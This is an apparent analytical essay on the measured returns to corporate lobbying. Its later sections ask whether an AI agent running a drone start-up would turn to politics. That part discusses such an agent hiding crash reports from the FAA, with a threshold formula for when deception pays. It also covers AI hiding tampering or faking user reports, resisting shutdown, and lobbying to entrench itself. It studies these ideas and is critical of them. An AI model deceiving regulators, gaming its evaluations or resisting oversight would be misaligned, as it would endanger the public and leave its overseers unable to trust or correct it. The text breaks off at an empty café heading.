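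For the median company, with assets of $5.09 billion, a $1 million increase in lobbying over the previous two years' spending was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings. Based on total spending instead of the increase, $1 million of lobbying was associated with $7.21 million in savings. The researchers regard these figures as upper limits, because earlier spending may have contributed.

The lower figure deserves more trust. An instrument is useful only if it predicts spending well, and Chen and colleagues cite a standard test that requires a score of at least 8.94. The ally's politics scored 39.59 for total lobbying but 2.79 for the increase in lobbying, so the $32 estimate fails the test. The $7 estimate still assumes that companies with conservative allies did not differ in other ways that affect foreign profits, such as industry. Without the instrument, the estimate roughly triples,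 to $21.6 million, which suggests that much of the apparent return comes from the kind of company that lobbies rather than from lobbying itself.

The researchers' formula also makes savings grow with the cube root of spending. Taken literally, a company that lobbied with $8 million instead of $1 million would save $14.4 million instead of $7.2 million, so the extra $7 million would barely pay for itself. The researchers chose the cube root to handle a few very large spenders, so the formula assumes that each dollar buys less than the one before and is not evidence for it.

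### Taxes and university earmarks

Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, looked beyond a single law to all American firms with public accounts. They compared each firm's spending on lobbying in one year with the share of its profit it paid in tax the next, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. For the average firm that lobbied, spending 1 percent more on lobbying was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower. *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012), a report by the consultancy Sonecon, converts this to $6 to $20 of tax benefits for each additional dollar spent on lobbying.

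The percentages cannot hold for large changes, because even at the low end a firm could eliminate a 35 percent tax rate by doubling its lobbying budget. The order of events also doesn't show that lobbying caused the lower tax rate. A firm about to build a factory will soon claim deductions for it, so it has good reason to lobby this year to keep those deductions in the law, but its tax rate would fall next year anyway. Richter and colleagues also used a statistical model to check whether the choice to lobby distorted their results. They argued that any distortion should be small because every firm wants lower taxes, but that doesn't explain why only one in ten lobbied.

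Universities offer a cleaner test because the law bars them from running political action committees, so researchers need not separate the effect of lobbying from that of campaign money. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, de Figueiredo and Silverman (2006) studied earmarks, sums that Congress directs to a named recipient, from 1997 to 1999. They used the overhead rate, the share added to a research grant for buildings and administration, as an instrument for lobbying. Universities negotiate this rate with federal agencies, not with the politicians who hand out earmarks, and a higher rate gives them a reason to lobby for more money.

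The result depended on who represented the university in Congress. A 10 percent increase in lobbying brought 2.8 percent more in earmarks if the university's member of the House of Representatives sat on the Appropriations Committee, which decides how Congress spends money, and 3.5 percent more if one of its senators sat on the Senate's equivalent committee. Universities with neither gained little or nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance. According to Marginal Revolution's *Academic rent-seeking and direct appropriations* (2005), a post on an economics blog, an extra dollar of lobbying went with more than $4.50 in earmarks for a university with a friend on a committee, and $1.56 for one without.

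These numbers bear on the question of why companies spend so little on politics when so much money is at stake. If 10 percent more lobbying brings in about 3 percent more money, an extra dollar earns only about a third of what the average dollar seems to have earned. A university that budgets by dividing its earmarks by its lobbying spending will therefore overestimate what more lobbying would bring in. The universities with an ally on a committee also spent less on lobbying than the others, although they got more for it.

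### Energy bills and a climate bill

The economist Karam Kang (a different Kang from the defender of Uber's lawbreaking) studied proposals that failed as well as those that passed in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015). She collected all 538 energy proposals from the 2007–2008 Congress, which appeared in 445 bills, and tracked each one separately because Congress often moves a proposal from a failing bill to another. She used lobbying reports to identify which of four groups (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) had lobbied on each proposal and on which side. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) describes her study in detail.

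Congress enacted 8 percent of the proposals overall, 1 percent of those that nobody lobbied on, and 24 percent of those on which two or more groups lobbied. Lobbying may explain only part of this difference, because groups choose to spend money on proposals that already have a chance.

To separate the lobbying from the choice of proposals, Kang treated each proposal as a contest. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

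pᵢ = sᵢ^β / Σⱼ sⱼ^β

Here sᵢ is what group i spends, the sum covers all the groups, and β measures how strongly spending affects the result. If drone firms spend $400,000 on a bill, private pilots spend $100,000 against it and β is 1, the drone firms have an 80 percent chance of winning. If both sides double their spending, they spend another $500,000 in total and the chance is still 80 percent. In Kang's full model, each proposal also has some chance of passing without lobbying, and some groups lobby more effectively than others.

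She then compared each proposal's estimated chance with and without lobbying. The difference ranged from 0.021 to 0.415 percentage points, and Kang's *Lobbying for Power* gives an average of 0.05. Yet the energy companies' average return was over 130 percent, from 137 percent for renewables to 152 percent for oil and gas. As in the worked example of the $1 billion rule, a small change in probability could bring a large return because the average proposal was worth more than $500 million to the groups concerned.

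A high average return on lobbying does not necessarily mean that companies should spend more. In Kang's model, a group keeps spending until one more dollar would bring back only a dollar. The average return is still high because the earlier dollars bring back much more.

Bombardini and Trebbi suspect a problem with the model, because money makes hardly any difference even where no group opposed a proposal, and $500 million seems a lot for a typical proposal. Opposition alone can't explain the small effect, since only about 40 percent of the spending cancelled out. Kang, in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, also accepts that lobbying may keep proposals from reaching Congress or change what they contain, and a study of whether proposals pass does not measure either effect.

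A single large bill can have a much greater effect on a company's value. The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits, passed the House in 2009 but died in the Senate. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated its effect on each company's value by comparing share price movements with prices in a prediction market, where traders bought contracts that paid out if such a law passed. For example, if news raised the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points and a coal company's shares fell 1 percent more than expected, the bill would have reduced that company's value by about 10 percent.

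Companies that stood to gain or lose more from a climate bill spent more on lobbying. According to economist Ashwin Rode's page at EPIC, an energy institute in Chicago, the average return was above 400 percent, and lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports a drop from 55 percent to 42, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, though each extra dollar achieved less for both groups. The 400 percent figure depends on a contest model much like Kang's, but with stakes taken from market prices instead of inferred from companies' lobbying spending.

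### What a connection is worth

Elections and resignations change which lobbyists have friends in office, regardless of how well each lobbyist is doing, so they give researchers something close to an experiment. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen used them in 2012 to study lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. They tracked each lobbyist's income over 22 periods, before and after the former employer left office, and compared it with the income of other lobbyists tied to the same party and chamber. Income fell by about a quarter when a senator left. *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) puts the drop at 23 percent, and Bombardini and Trebbi put it at 25 percent.

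The lobbyist knew just as much about tax or aviation law after the senator left, so clients had evidently been paying partly for the contact. Marianne Bertrand and two colleagues similarly found that when a politician moved to a committee with different subjects, the lobbyists connected to that politician tended to change subjects too. But these studies measure what clients pay, and clients may overestimate what they are buying.

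Other researchers have looked at what companies themselves gain or lose when a politician's position changes. Most of these studies concern campaign money, which companies often use alongside lobbying.

| What changed | Which companies the researchers compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A senator left the Republican Party in May 2001 and gave the Democrats control of the Senate | Companies that had given more to Republicans, and the rest | The Republicans' donors lost share value |
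| Candidates narrowly won or lost special elections to Congress | Donors to the winners and donors to the losers | The winners' donors gained about 3 percent in share value |
| A politician unexpectedly left office | Government contractors that had donated to the politician, and others | The donors got worse terms when they renegotiated |
| A politician lost a committee seat | Companies that had donated to the politician, and others | The donors' market power declined |

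Share prices also move when the rules on lobbying tighten. The lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to corruption in January 2006, and the S&P 500 companies that had lobbied most lost more value than the rest in the days around his plea. Congress responded to the scandal in 2007 with a law restricting lobbyists. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* reports that shares in companies that lobby fell 0.7 percent more than expected over three days and 1.4 percent over 21 days.

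These falls show that investors thought lobbying was worth more than it cost, but investors could have been wrong. All the companies were also affected on the same date, so any other news that week that hurt large regulated companies would produce the same pattern. The narrow elections are better evidence, because it is a matter of luck which donors end up with an ally in Congress. The 3 percent gain is an average for those donors, so it is little guide to what an ordinary company would gain from another donation.

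The most recent work gives clearer evidence of why people donate than of what they receive in return. Edoardo Teso (2025) found that when a member of Congress joined a committee that mattered to a company's business, the company's executives and directors gave that member 11 percent more. Bombardini and Trebbi treat this as evidence that much supposedly personal giving is strategic. Executives who direct their own money this way probably believe it achieves something, but they may be wrong.

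### Studies that find nothing, or a loss

Michael Hadani and Douglas Schuler's *In Search of El Dorado* (2013) tracked 943 large listed American companies from 1998 to 2008. Companies that invested more in politics had lower market values, and those that had kept investing for years also had lower profits. Companies with former officials on their boards did worse in the stock market than those without. In regulated industries, however, political spending went with higher market value. Their larger 2025 study again found no clear benefit.

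Selection can make the returns to lobbying look lower than they are, as well as higher. Microsoft, for example, began to lobby heavily when the government was trying to break it up. A company in trouble will spend more on lobbying while its share price falls, even if the lobbying helps. Managers may also spend on politics because they enjoy it or hope for a post in government, in which case the spending does lose shareholders money. Hadani and Schuler's results cannot distinguish these explanations, but they make it hard to believe that the average company earns anything like $220 per dollar, because a gain that large would show up in its accounts.

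Other correlational evidence is positive. Sonecon cites a 2010 working paper by Hui Chen and two co-authors, in which each dollar of lobbying was associated with $24 to $44 more in income, and the firms that lobbied most intensively beat the stock market by 5.5 to 6.7 percent a year for three years. Successful companies can afford more lobbyists, so this comparison is as vulnerable to confounding as the negative one.

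For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists randomly selected 98 issues before Congress, identified nearly 2,200 advocates and followed each issue for up to four years. The two sides usually had similar resources, because a typical side was a mixture of companies, citizen groups and government agencies. Policy mostly stayed the same, but when it changed, it tended to change a lot.

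This does not show that lobbying is useless. Much of the money in politics may go toward matching opponents who would otherwise gain an advantage, so a company could be right to spend it and still see no gain.

### Gains and costs that leave no trace

Bombardini and Trebbi point out that many companies lobby to stop a proposal or keep a subsidy, and when they succeed the law does not change. A researcher who looks for changes in policy will record these successes as lobbying with no result, which makes the measured return too low. Ignoring failed campaigns makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

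Threats and votes can win favours without any recorded spending, which makes the return on political spending look higher than it is. In 2000, agricultural companies' political committees gave less than $3.7 million to candidates, and farming received $22 billion in federal subsidies, or about $6,000 for each dollar donated. When Bombardini and Trebbi also count the votes of some 4 million farmers and farm workers, which they value at up to $400 each, the ratio falls to $13.70 to $1. They estimate that a campaign donation itself earns 10 to 20 percent a year, similar to an ordinary investment.

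Lobbying's returns are also hard to measure because most companies that lobby do so year after year. If a company spends $100,000 on lobbying every year and wins a $1 million government contract every year, it may owe the contract to its lobbyists or to its prices. As de Figueiredo and Richter explain, nobody can tell which until the pattern changes. Such changes are rare, so researchers have to wait for politicians to lose elections or change committees. The findings apply best to companies that already have ties to a politician.

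### Political connections and innovation

A company can grow by making a better product or by getting better treatment from government, and managers may put their effort into whichever is easier. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Francesca Lotti tested this with Italian data from 1993 to 2014 in *Connecting to Power* (2023). Italian local politicians often keep an ordinary job while in office, so the researchers matched the national register of local politicians to social security records and counted a company as connected if it employed a local politician. They added data from company accounts, election results and patents.

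Political connections were common among large companies. In a given market, the leading companies were much more likely than their competitors to employ a politician and much less likely to innovate. Connected companies survived longer and grew faster in sales and employment, but they did not become more productive.

Growing companies might be more likely to hire people who go into politics. To rule this out, the researchers compared companies connected to politicians on the winning side of close local elections with companies connected to the losing side. The companies on the winning side then grew faster, again without any gain in productivity. This is the strongest part of the evidence because the elections were close, so the two groups of companies should have been much alike beforehand.

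In the study's model, political connections may help a company but hurt the economy. A politician on the payroll can help a company get past slow permits and awkward rules, so it produces more, which is good for customers in the short run. A newcomer with a better product but no politician still faces those obstacles, so fewer newcomers replace old companies. The researchers found that this replacement was less common in industries with a larger share of connected companies.

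In a 2019 study of American lobbying, Federico Huneeus and In Song Kim found that 10 percent more lobbying raised a company's revenue by 3 percent. To isolate the effect of lobbying, they used changes in the committee seats of home-state senators, which companies can't control. In their model of the whole economy, federal lobbying cuts productivity by 22 percent, though that figure depends heavily on the model. About three fifths of the loss comes from capital going to companies that lobby instead of more productive ones, and the rest from new companies that never start. The revenue figure looks too large to be a general rule, since it implies that a company with $10 billion in sales and a $1 million lobbying budget could add $300 million in sales by spending another $100,000 on lobbying. It more likely applies to companies whose senator has just joined a useful committee.

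The 2004 tax break was also a political gain without much technical progress. Congress intended the money companies brought home to fund investment and jobs in America. Chen and colleagues cite research in which each extra dollar brought home was associated with 60 to 92 cents more in payments to shareholders. Companies that had been cutting their research budgets were more likely to bring money home.

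Politics and good engineering are not always alternatives. A company that can't sell anything until an official agrees needs both a permit and a working product. Cruise won its permits and Hyperloop Technologies had political connections, but neither business survived. The Italian companies were mostly established ones that already had customers, and employing a local councillor is different from hiring a lobbyist in Washington. The Italian evidence is a warning to companies that already dominate their market, when hiring another politician may protect that position more cheaply than hiring another engineer.

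### What a profit-seeking firm should infer

A company should ask how much its own money would change the odds, rather than rely on the famous ratios. The research suggests that the change is likely to be largest when the company has a friend in the right position, as the universities did, or is defending against a proposal, as the opponents of the climate bill were. The company should also look at who else is lobbying, because allies reduce what its own money adds and opponents may cancel its effect.

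For the drone start-up, this makes a general rule a poor target. Suppose Part 108 is worth $20 million to the firm. Much larger companies want the same rule, and another $100,000 might raise the chance of adoption by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $2,000. The firm would do better to pay a modest subscription to a trade association. The cheapest way for a small technical firm to gain influence is often to produce good evidence that its product works. An exemption for the start-up's own aircraft might be worth only $5 million, but nobody else is asking for it. If two months of an engineer's time, costing $30,000, produce flight data that raise the chance of approval by five percentage points, the expected gain is $250,000.

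Lobbying is also riskier for the start-up than for Microsoft. In the example of the $1 billion rule, lobbying changes the outcome once in every 500 attempts. A large company with hundreds of issues before Congress and agencies can spread this risk across them and earn roughly the average return. A firm with one issue will almost certainly see no result, and it may need the money for salaries. Along with the cost of starting, this risk helps explain why it is mostly large companies that lobby.

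When the firm's survival depends on the decision, as when the FAA is deciding whether the start-up may fly at all, V is the value of the whole company. For a company worth $50 million, an extra percentage point in the chance of approval is worth $500,000, and nearly any lawful way of getting it will look worth paying for. Dishonest ways may look worthwhile too if the firm counts only that chance and ignores what happens when somebody finds the missing crash report.

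## Would an AI told to make a venture succeed have a reason to engage in politics?

A better chance of approval is worth the same to a firm whether a person or an AI agent runs it. Suppose the drone start-up puts its agent in charge of the whole venture and tells it to have the service running in fifty cities within two years. The argument that the agent would have a reason to turn to politics has four premises:

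1. The agent's success depends on what happens to the venture in the world.
2. Official decisions lie on the path to that success.
3. The agent can predict those decisions and affect them.
4. Nothing rules political engagement out, and no other route is cheaper.

If all four are true, political engagement serves the agent's goal. Here, having a reason means only that an action would make success more likely and that the agent could work this out. A chess program has the same kind of reason to protect its queen. The agent doesn't need ambition or opinions about government, and its instructions don't need to mention politics. It might also have stronger reasons not to act.

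### What approval is worth

Let p be the chance that a venture's drone works well enough to sell, and q the chance that officials approve it. If the two are independent and the venture needs both, its chance of success is p × q. Better engineering then raises the chance of success by q times the rise in p, and progress on approval raises it by p times the rise in q.

The start-up has a good prototype and a difficult approval ahead. Suppose its product has a 90 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of being approved, which gives the venture a 27 percent chance of success. Raising the chance that the product works to 95 percent lifts that to 28.5 percent, while raising the chance of approval to 50 percent lifts it to 45 percent, a gain 12 times as large. If success is worth $50 million, the better approval odds are worth $9 million and the better engineering $750,000.

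Better engineering also makes approval matter more, because a permit is useless if the drone can't fly. The table shows this with q fixed at 0.3.

| Chance the drone works | Chance of success | Most that better engineering could add | Gain from raising approval to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 24 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 15% | 15 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 27% | 3 points | 18 points |
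| 99% | 29.7% | 0.3 points | 19.8 points |

If the prototype is poor, the agent should work on the drone. But an agent that is very good at engineering will soon have little left to gain from improving the drone, and regulatory approval will then be the main obstacle to its success.

These calculations leave out the effort each gain takes. Raising p by five points might take a week of work, while raising q by twenty points might take a year of hearings. Working on approval is the better choice only if it takes less than 12 times as much effort. Engineering and approval also affect each other. If the test flights that raise p to 0.95 also persuade the inspectors, so that q rises to 0.4, the chance of success becomes 38 percent. Most of that gain comes from the higher chance of approval, even though the agent only tested its drone.

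For a product that needs no licence, as with Microsoft's early software, q is close to 1 and politics can add almost nothing.

### When the job ends with a design

Many AI systems will never run a venture. If the start-up asks an AI only to design a drone that can carry two kilograms for ten miles, the job is finished when the design passes its tests, whatever the value of q.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, from strategies that can be judged only by their long-term results, such as a plan to raise a company's value over a decade. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from the first kind. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute similarly described advanced AI as a collection of services, in which agents are one product among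 many.

The start-up could work this way, with one system designing the aircraft, another checking it and people dealing with the FAA. But firms want results and may judge even narrow tasks by them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a reply to Barak and Edelman. A company can assess an AI's code by reading it and asking for an explanation, or by running it and watching what users do. The second method is more informative, but it also rewards code that hides faults or fakes user reports.

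If the company later discovers the tampering and trains the AI against it, the AI may stop tampering, or it may stop only the kinds that somebody would eventually notice. Hiding tampering permanently requires planning further ahead, so a company that wanted short tasks done could end up with an AI that pursues long-term goals. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 percent chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

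Another commenter replied that employers would deal with such an AI quickly, because it would hurt them the way a dishonest employee does. This is less reassuring in the drone firm's case, because a misleading safety file helps the firm at first while endangering the people under the flight path.

If an agent writes the start-up's applications, the start-up could score it on whether an independent reviewer finds them accurate and complete, or on whether the FAA approves them. Only scoring by approvals gives the agent a reason to influence the FAA.

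### Ways around the regulator

Official decisions may block one product but not another. American aviation rules do not cover flights inside buildings, so the start-up could sell drones that count stock in warehouses. Suppose that business has a 90 percent chance of being worth $20 million, for an expected value of $18 million. Parcel delivery has a 27 percent chance of being worth $50 million, for an expected value of $13.5 million. An agent told to make the company as valuable as possible should switch to warehouses rather than seek FAA approval. But if the agent could raise q to 0.5, delivery would be worth $22.5 million, and the agent should stay with delivery and seek approval as long as that costs less than $4.5 million.

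An agent told to deliver parcels in fifty cities can't switch to a business that involves less contact with government. A narrow instruction removes the routes that avoid government, though it may look safer because it leaves less room for surprises. Moving to another country gives the agent a wider choice of regulators, but it then has to deal with the officials there.

The agent can make the product comply with the rules or try to get the rules changed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a similar choice in social media, where an algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks can learn users' preferences or change them. An agent with a fixed objective will take whichever route is easier unless somebody has told it which one to take.

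### Predicting and persuading officials

Barak and Edelman give the best-developed reasons to doubt that an AI could plan a political campaign much better than people can. They argue that extra intelligence helps less with longer-range predictions. For example, a complex weather model beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks in longer forecasts. They think the same is true of companies and countries, because these involve many people who are hard to predict.

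Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the AI chief executive would have much of an advantage, if any. They cite Swedish army tests of men's cognitive ability, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored about 1.2. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1 percent. Christiano called this the weakest point in the essay, because chief executives are still unusually able, experience matters a great deal, and companies don't always choose the best candidate.

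Barak and Edelman also argue that long campaigns are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a one in ten chance of leading to a dead end, about 12 percent of twenty-step attempts succeed, but only half a percent of fifty-step attempts do. An AI that learns only from the final result would rarely see a success. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it much more widely, but a two-year approval process still provides very few results to learn from.

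Barak and Edelman's argument weakens the case that an AI would reshape aviation law over ten years. It matters much less for the drone agent, which needs no advantage over a human lobbyist. Lobbying makes sense for the agent whenever the gain in q is worth more than the cost, and human managers lobby on that basis without special foresight. Many of the agent's decisions are also near-term. For example, a city council might vote on a launch site in three months, with a published agenda and years of recorded votes. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be useful on medium-range problems like this. In their preferred arrangement, the human chief executive would have the same reason to lobby, and the AI advisers would draft the letters.

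Predicting officials is easier than changing their minds. Barak and Edelman are sceptical that intelligence brings great powers of persuasion, and note that being cleverer than a dog doesn't help much in getting it to give up a bone. Firms that get their way often have something to offer besides arguments, such as Walmart's thousands of voters in Arkansas. The agent might write a senator an excellent letter, but it would be writing for a company with a dozen employees. The company's best asset is probably its flight data, which officials need and nobody else has.

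### From an application to a hidden crash

The argument is strongest for seeking permission from government. If the start-up needs a certificate and never applies, q is zero for any lawful service. Applying costs little compared with the value of the venture, and the owner who set the goal almost certainly expects it. The agent therefore has a reason to apply unless the venture needs no approval or the agent's job ends with a design.

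The argument is also fairly strong for supplying information to officials, but only where they have some discretion and the firm knows something they don't. The agent would have good reason to send the FAA its collision-avoidance data in support of an exemption for its own drone, but much less reason to spend money on a general rule that larger firms already want. The better estimates of lobbying's returns suggest that the agent should choose its cases carefully, rather than lobby constantly as it might if lobbying usually returned hundreds of dollars per dollar.

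A company needs customers or voters it can mobilise to put pressure on politicians. A start-up that hasn't launched its service has none, so an AI agent working for it would gain little by threatening a council. Once thousands of households in a city rely on the start-up's deliveries, the same agent with the same goal would have a reason to message them before a council vote.

Deception has to survive the chance of discovery. Let h be the best chance of approval by honest means, k the chance if the agent leaves the crashes out of the file, and d the chance that officials find out and end the venture. Hiding the crashes improves the odds only if

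k × (1 − d) > h, or d < 1 − h/k

If h is 0.3 and k is 0.5, deception is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is below 40 percent. If honest flight data would raise h to 0.45, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Even this overstates the case for deception, because an uninvestigated fault may cause another crash.

An agent therefore has the least reason to deceive when it has a good honest alternative. If the drone is so unsafe that h is zero, lying improves the agent's odds unless discovery is certain. Deadlines make this worse. If the owner judges the agent after two years and the missing crash reports surface in the third, the discovery doesn't count against it. The reason to deceive is thus weak for a sound venture and strong for the kind that ought to fail, which regulation exists largely to stop.

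Researchers who test for dangerous intermediate goals also distinguish between these cases. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, gives an AI judge a definition limited to unintended goals that nobody requested, such as deception or avoiding shutdown. Hiding a crash would fit that definition, while filing an application hardly would. A customer campaign that the owner never mentioned is harder to classify, because some owners would be delighted by it and others horrified.

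### Instrumental goals in general

The drone agent's situation illustrates a broader argument, made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that intelligent agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the usual ones, including self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. Even a machine built only to calculate digits of pi could always use more hardware. Political influence would fit on the list, since a friendly regulator is useful to businesses as different as an airline, a drug company and a casino.

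The claim about the venture needs fewer assumptions than this general thesis. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict the behaviour of agents whose final goals are unknown. Here the owner has stated the goal, and it clearly requires official approval.

Critics of the general thesis have focused on the step from what is useful to an agent to what it will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents reach many different goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

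Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They showed that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as good as keeping fewer. Since a shut-down agent has no options left, most reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

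Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. Dreamland offers many options, so by Turner's reasoning most agents should go there, and developers could make AI safe by offering it. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then counting options does not predict whether an agent would avoid shutdown either.

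The argument about the venture doesn't count possible goals, so this objection doesn't affect it, but Thorstad's bank robbery example does. An agent that values honesty as well as the venture's success may have an overwhelming reason not to hide the crashes. The same values wouldn't stop it from commenting on a proposed rule, because lobbying is legal and most people don't think it wrong. Thorstad's argument is therefore a reason to think deception less likely, but it barely changes how likely ordinary lobbying is.

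He also offers some evidence that language models have such values. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused for moral reasons. That is encouraging but only weak evidence about the drone agent, which would be deciding, after months of delay, whether to leave two reports out of a long file, a less obvious wrong. Experiments that put AI systems in such positions are better evidence.

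Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the general thesis that they will. He treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes it could bring about, and proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose more power over less, on several definitions of "more". However, many situations can't be ranked by how much power they give the agent.

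We can apply his proof to the drone rule. Suppose the rule could take four forms. A seat on an advisory committee would let the firm block any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. A lobbying campaign would give one form a 50 percent chance and the others about 17 percent each. If the firm could accept three of the four forms, the seat guarantees success and the campaign gives it an 83 percent chance. If the firm needs one particular form, the seat gives it a 33 percent chance and the campaign 50 percent. Neither option is more powerful for every goal, so the agent's choice depends on which goal it has.

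Tarsney expects the thesis to predict most about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. He thinks it may predict little in a world like the present one, where nobody comes close to that and seeking power is risky. He also notes that an agent could be averse to seeking power. A start-up that needs one exemption is far from absolute power, and its reason to seek that exemption comes from its own circumstances.

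### Does steering stop at technical problems?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, quotes their view that a mind "trained to succeed" is "trained to want". By wanting, they mean steering towards an outcome whatever gets in the way, as a chess program steers towards checkmate.

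Soares had set out the reasoning in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Long tasks in the real world keep going wrong, and an AI can finish them only if it notices each obstacle, finds a way past it and returns to its target. Soares concludes that such an AI would treat people who tried to shut it down as one more obstacle. For the drone agent, a refused permit would be the same kind of obstacle as a failed motor. Both leave parcels undelivered, and the agent would use much the same skills on each, such as finding the cause, listing alternatives and trying the most promising.

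This is a good argument that an agent able to run a whole venture will also be able to do politics, but a weaker one that the agent will use any means available. Engineers who are good at getting past obstacles don't usually bribe inspectors. In a reply to Soares's post, one critic suggested that an AI could be strongly motivated both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, with integrity winning when they conflict. The critic also suggested designing the AI's motivation so that it doesn't extend to betraying people, or not building AIs that pursue long tasks without human involvement.

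Another review of the book, *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, proposes that developers aim for AI with superhuman ability to predict but only weak ability to steer. The start-up could ask such a system how the council would vote on each of five launch sites, and a person would then decide what to do, which might still include lobbying.

Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard it is to align superhuman AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the second question, he argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that other people and AI systems might resist. The drone agent faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because private pilots, rival operators and residents who dislike the noise can use AI agents too, and their efforts may cancel out its own.

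### How far an AI agent resembles a firm

Most evidence about when political activity benefits a venture comes from firms, so it applies to AI agents only as far as they resemble firms. Some people say corporations are already a kind of misaligned superintelligence. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, which presents a video by the AI safety educator Robert Miles, explains that corporations outperform individuals at many tasks and pursue profit, which is not the same as what humanity wants.

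The comparison between corporations and AI agents has limits. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, corporations are superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* likewise calls them superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense. Some political work can be divided this way. For example, copies of an agent could read the minutes of five hundred city councils in a night, which would take a firm a large staff. But an agent has no obvious advantage over a good lobbyist in gaining a committee chair's trust, which can't be divided.

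A firm is also less single-minded than the agent in the argument. Most of its engineers, lawyers and lobbyists never consider tactics outside their own jobs, while an agent in charge of the whole venture does all these jobs and can move effort between them whenever that would raise p × q. The agent might also engage in less politics than a firm, because managers sometimes lobby for reasons of their own, and an agent judged only by results would drop a campaign that wasn't working.

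Staff can also restrain a firm by refusing to cooperate or by talking to a journalist, as Uber's former lobbyist did when he leaked its records. Hiding two crashes from the FAA takes the cooperation of the people who wrote the reports, the people who compiled the file and probably a lawyer. An agent that compiles the file alone needs nobody's cooperation. Copies of the same agent are a poor substitute for independent colleagues, because an argument that convinces one will probably convince them all.

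The threat of prison is part of how the law deters people, but nobody can imprison an AI agent. Its owners can still be imprisoned or fined, so the law restrains the agent only if its instructions or training make it take those risks into account. An owner who asks only for "fifty cities in two years" has not told it to consider the penalties.

A firm cares about its reputation with officials because it will need them again. An AI agent would have the same reason to care if its owner judged it over many years and applications. An agent scored on a single launch has less reason to protect a relationship that somebody else will need later.

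An agent can also have a reason to engage in politics over its own future. *The Steering Problem*, an essay about keeping AI useful to people, warns that machine intelligence could entrench itself. It imagines a profit-maximising corporation that pays people to protect it, appeals for equal treatment on moral grounds or campaigns to change policy. If a state considered a law against letting AI agents run companies, the drone agent would have the same kind of reason to oppose it as to oppose a ban on drones, since either could stop the deliveries.

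Much of this changes if people keep making the decisions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts. The paper treats AI as a tool and rejects the idea that AI will determine its own future. If a manager at the start-up must approve every letter to an official and sign every safety file, the manager is responsible for what the agent does and can lose their job or go to prison over it. The manager can do this for a dozen applications, but if the agent drafts four hundred submissions a week to fifty cities, the manager will not be able to read them all carefully.

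## What have AI systems done when their work involved officials or rules?

In April 2026 Mona, an AI agent belonging to Andon Labs, began running a café in Stockholm and had to deal with the Swedish police and the city's alcohol licensing department. Andon Labs is a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run and observes the results. Mona's work there is the closest real case to that of the drone start-up's agent, though the stakes were much smaller.

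### The café in Stockholm

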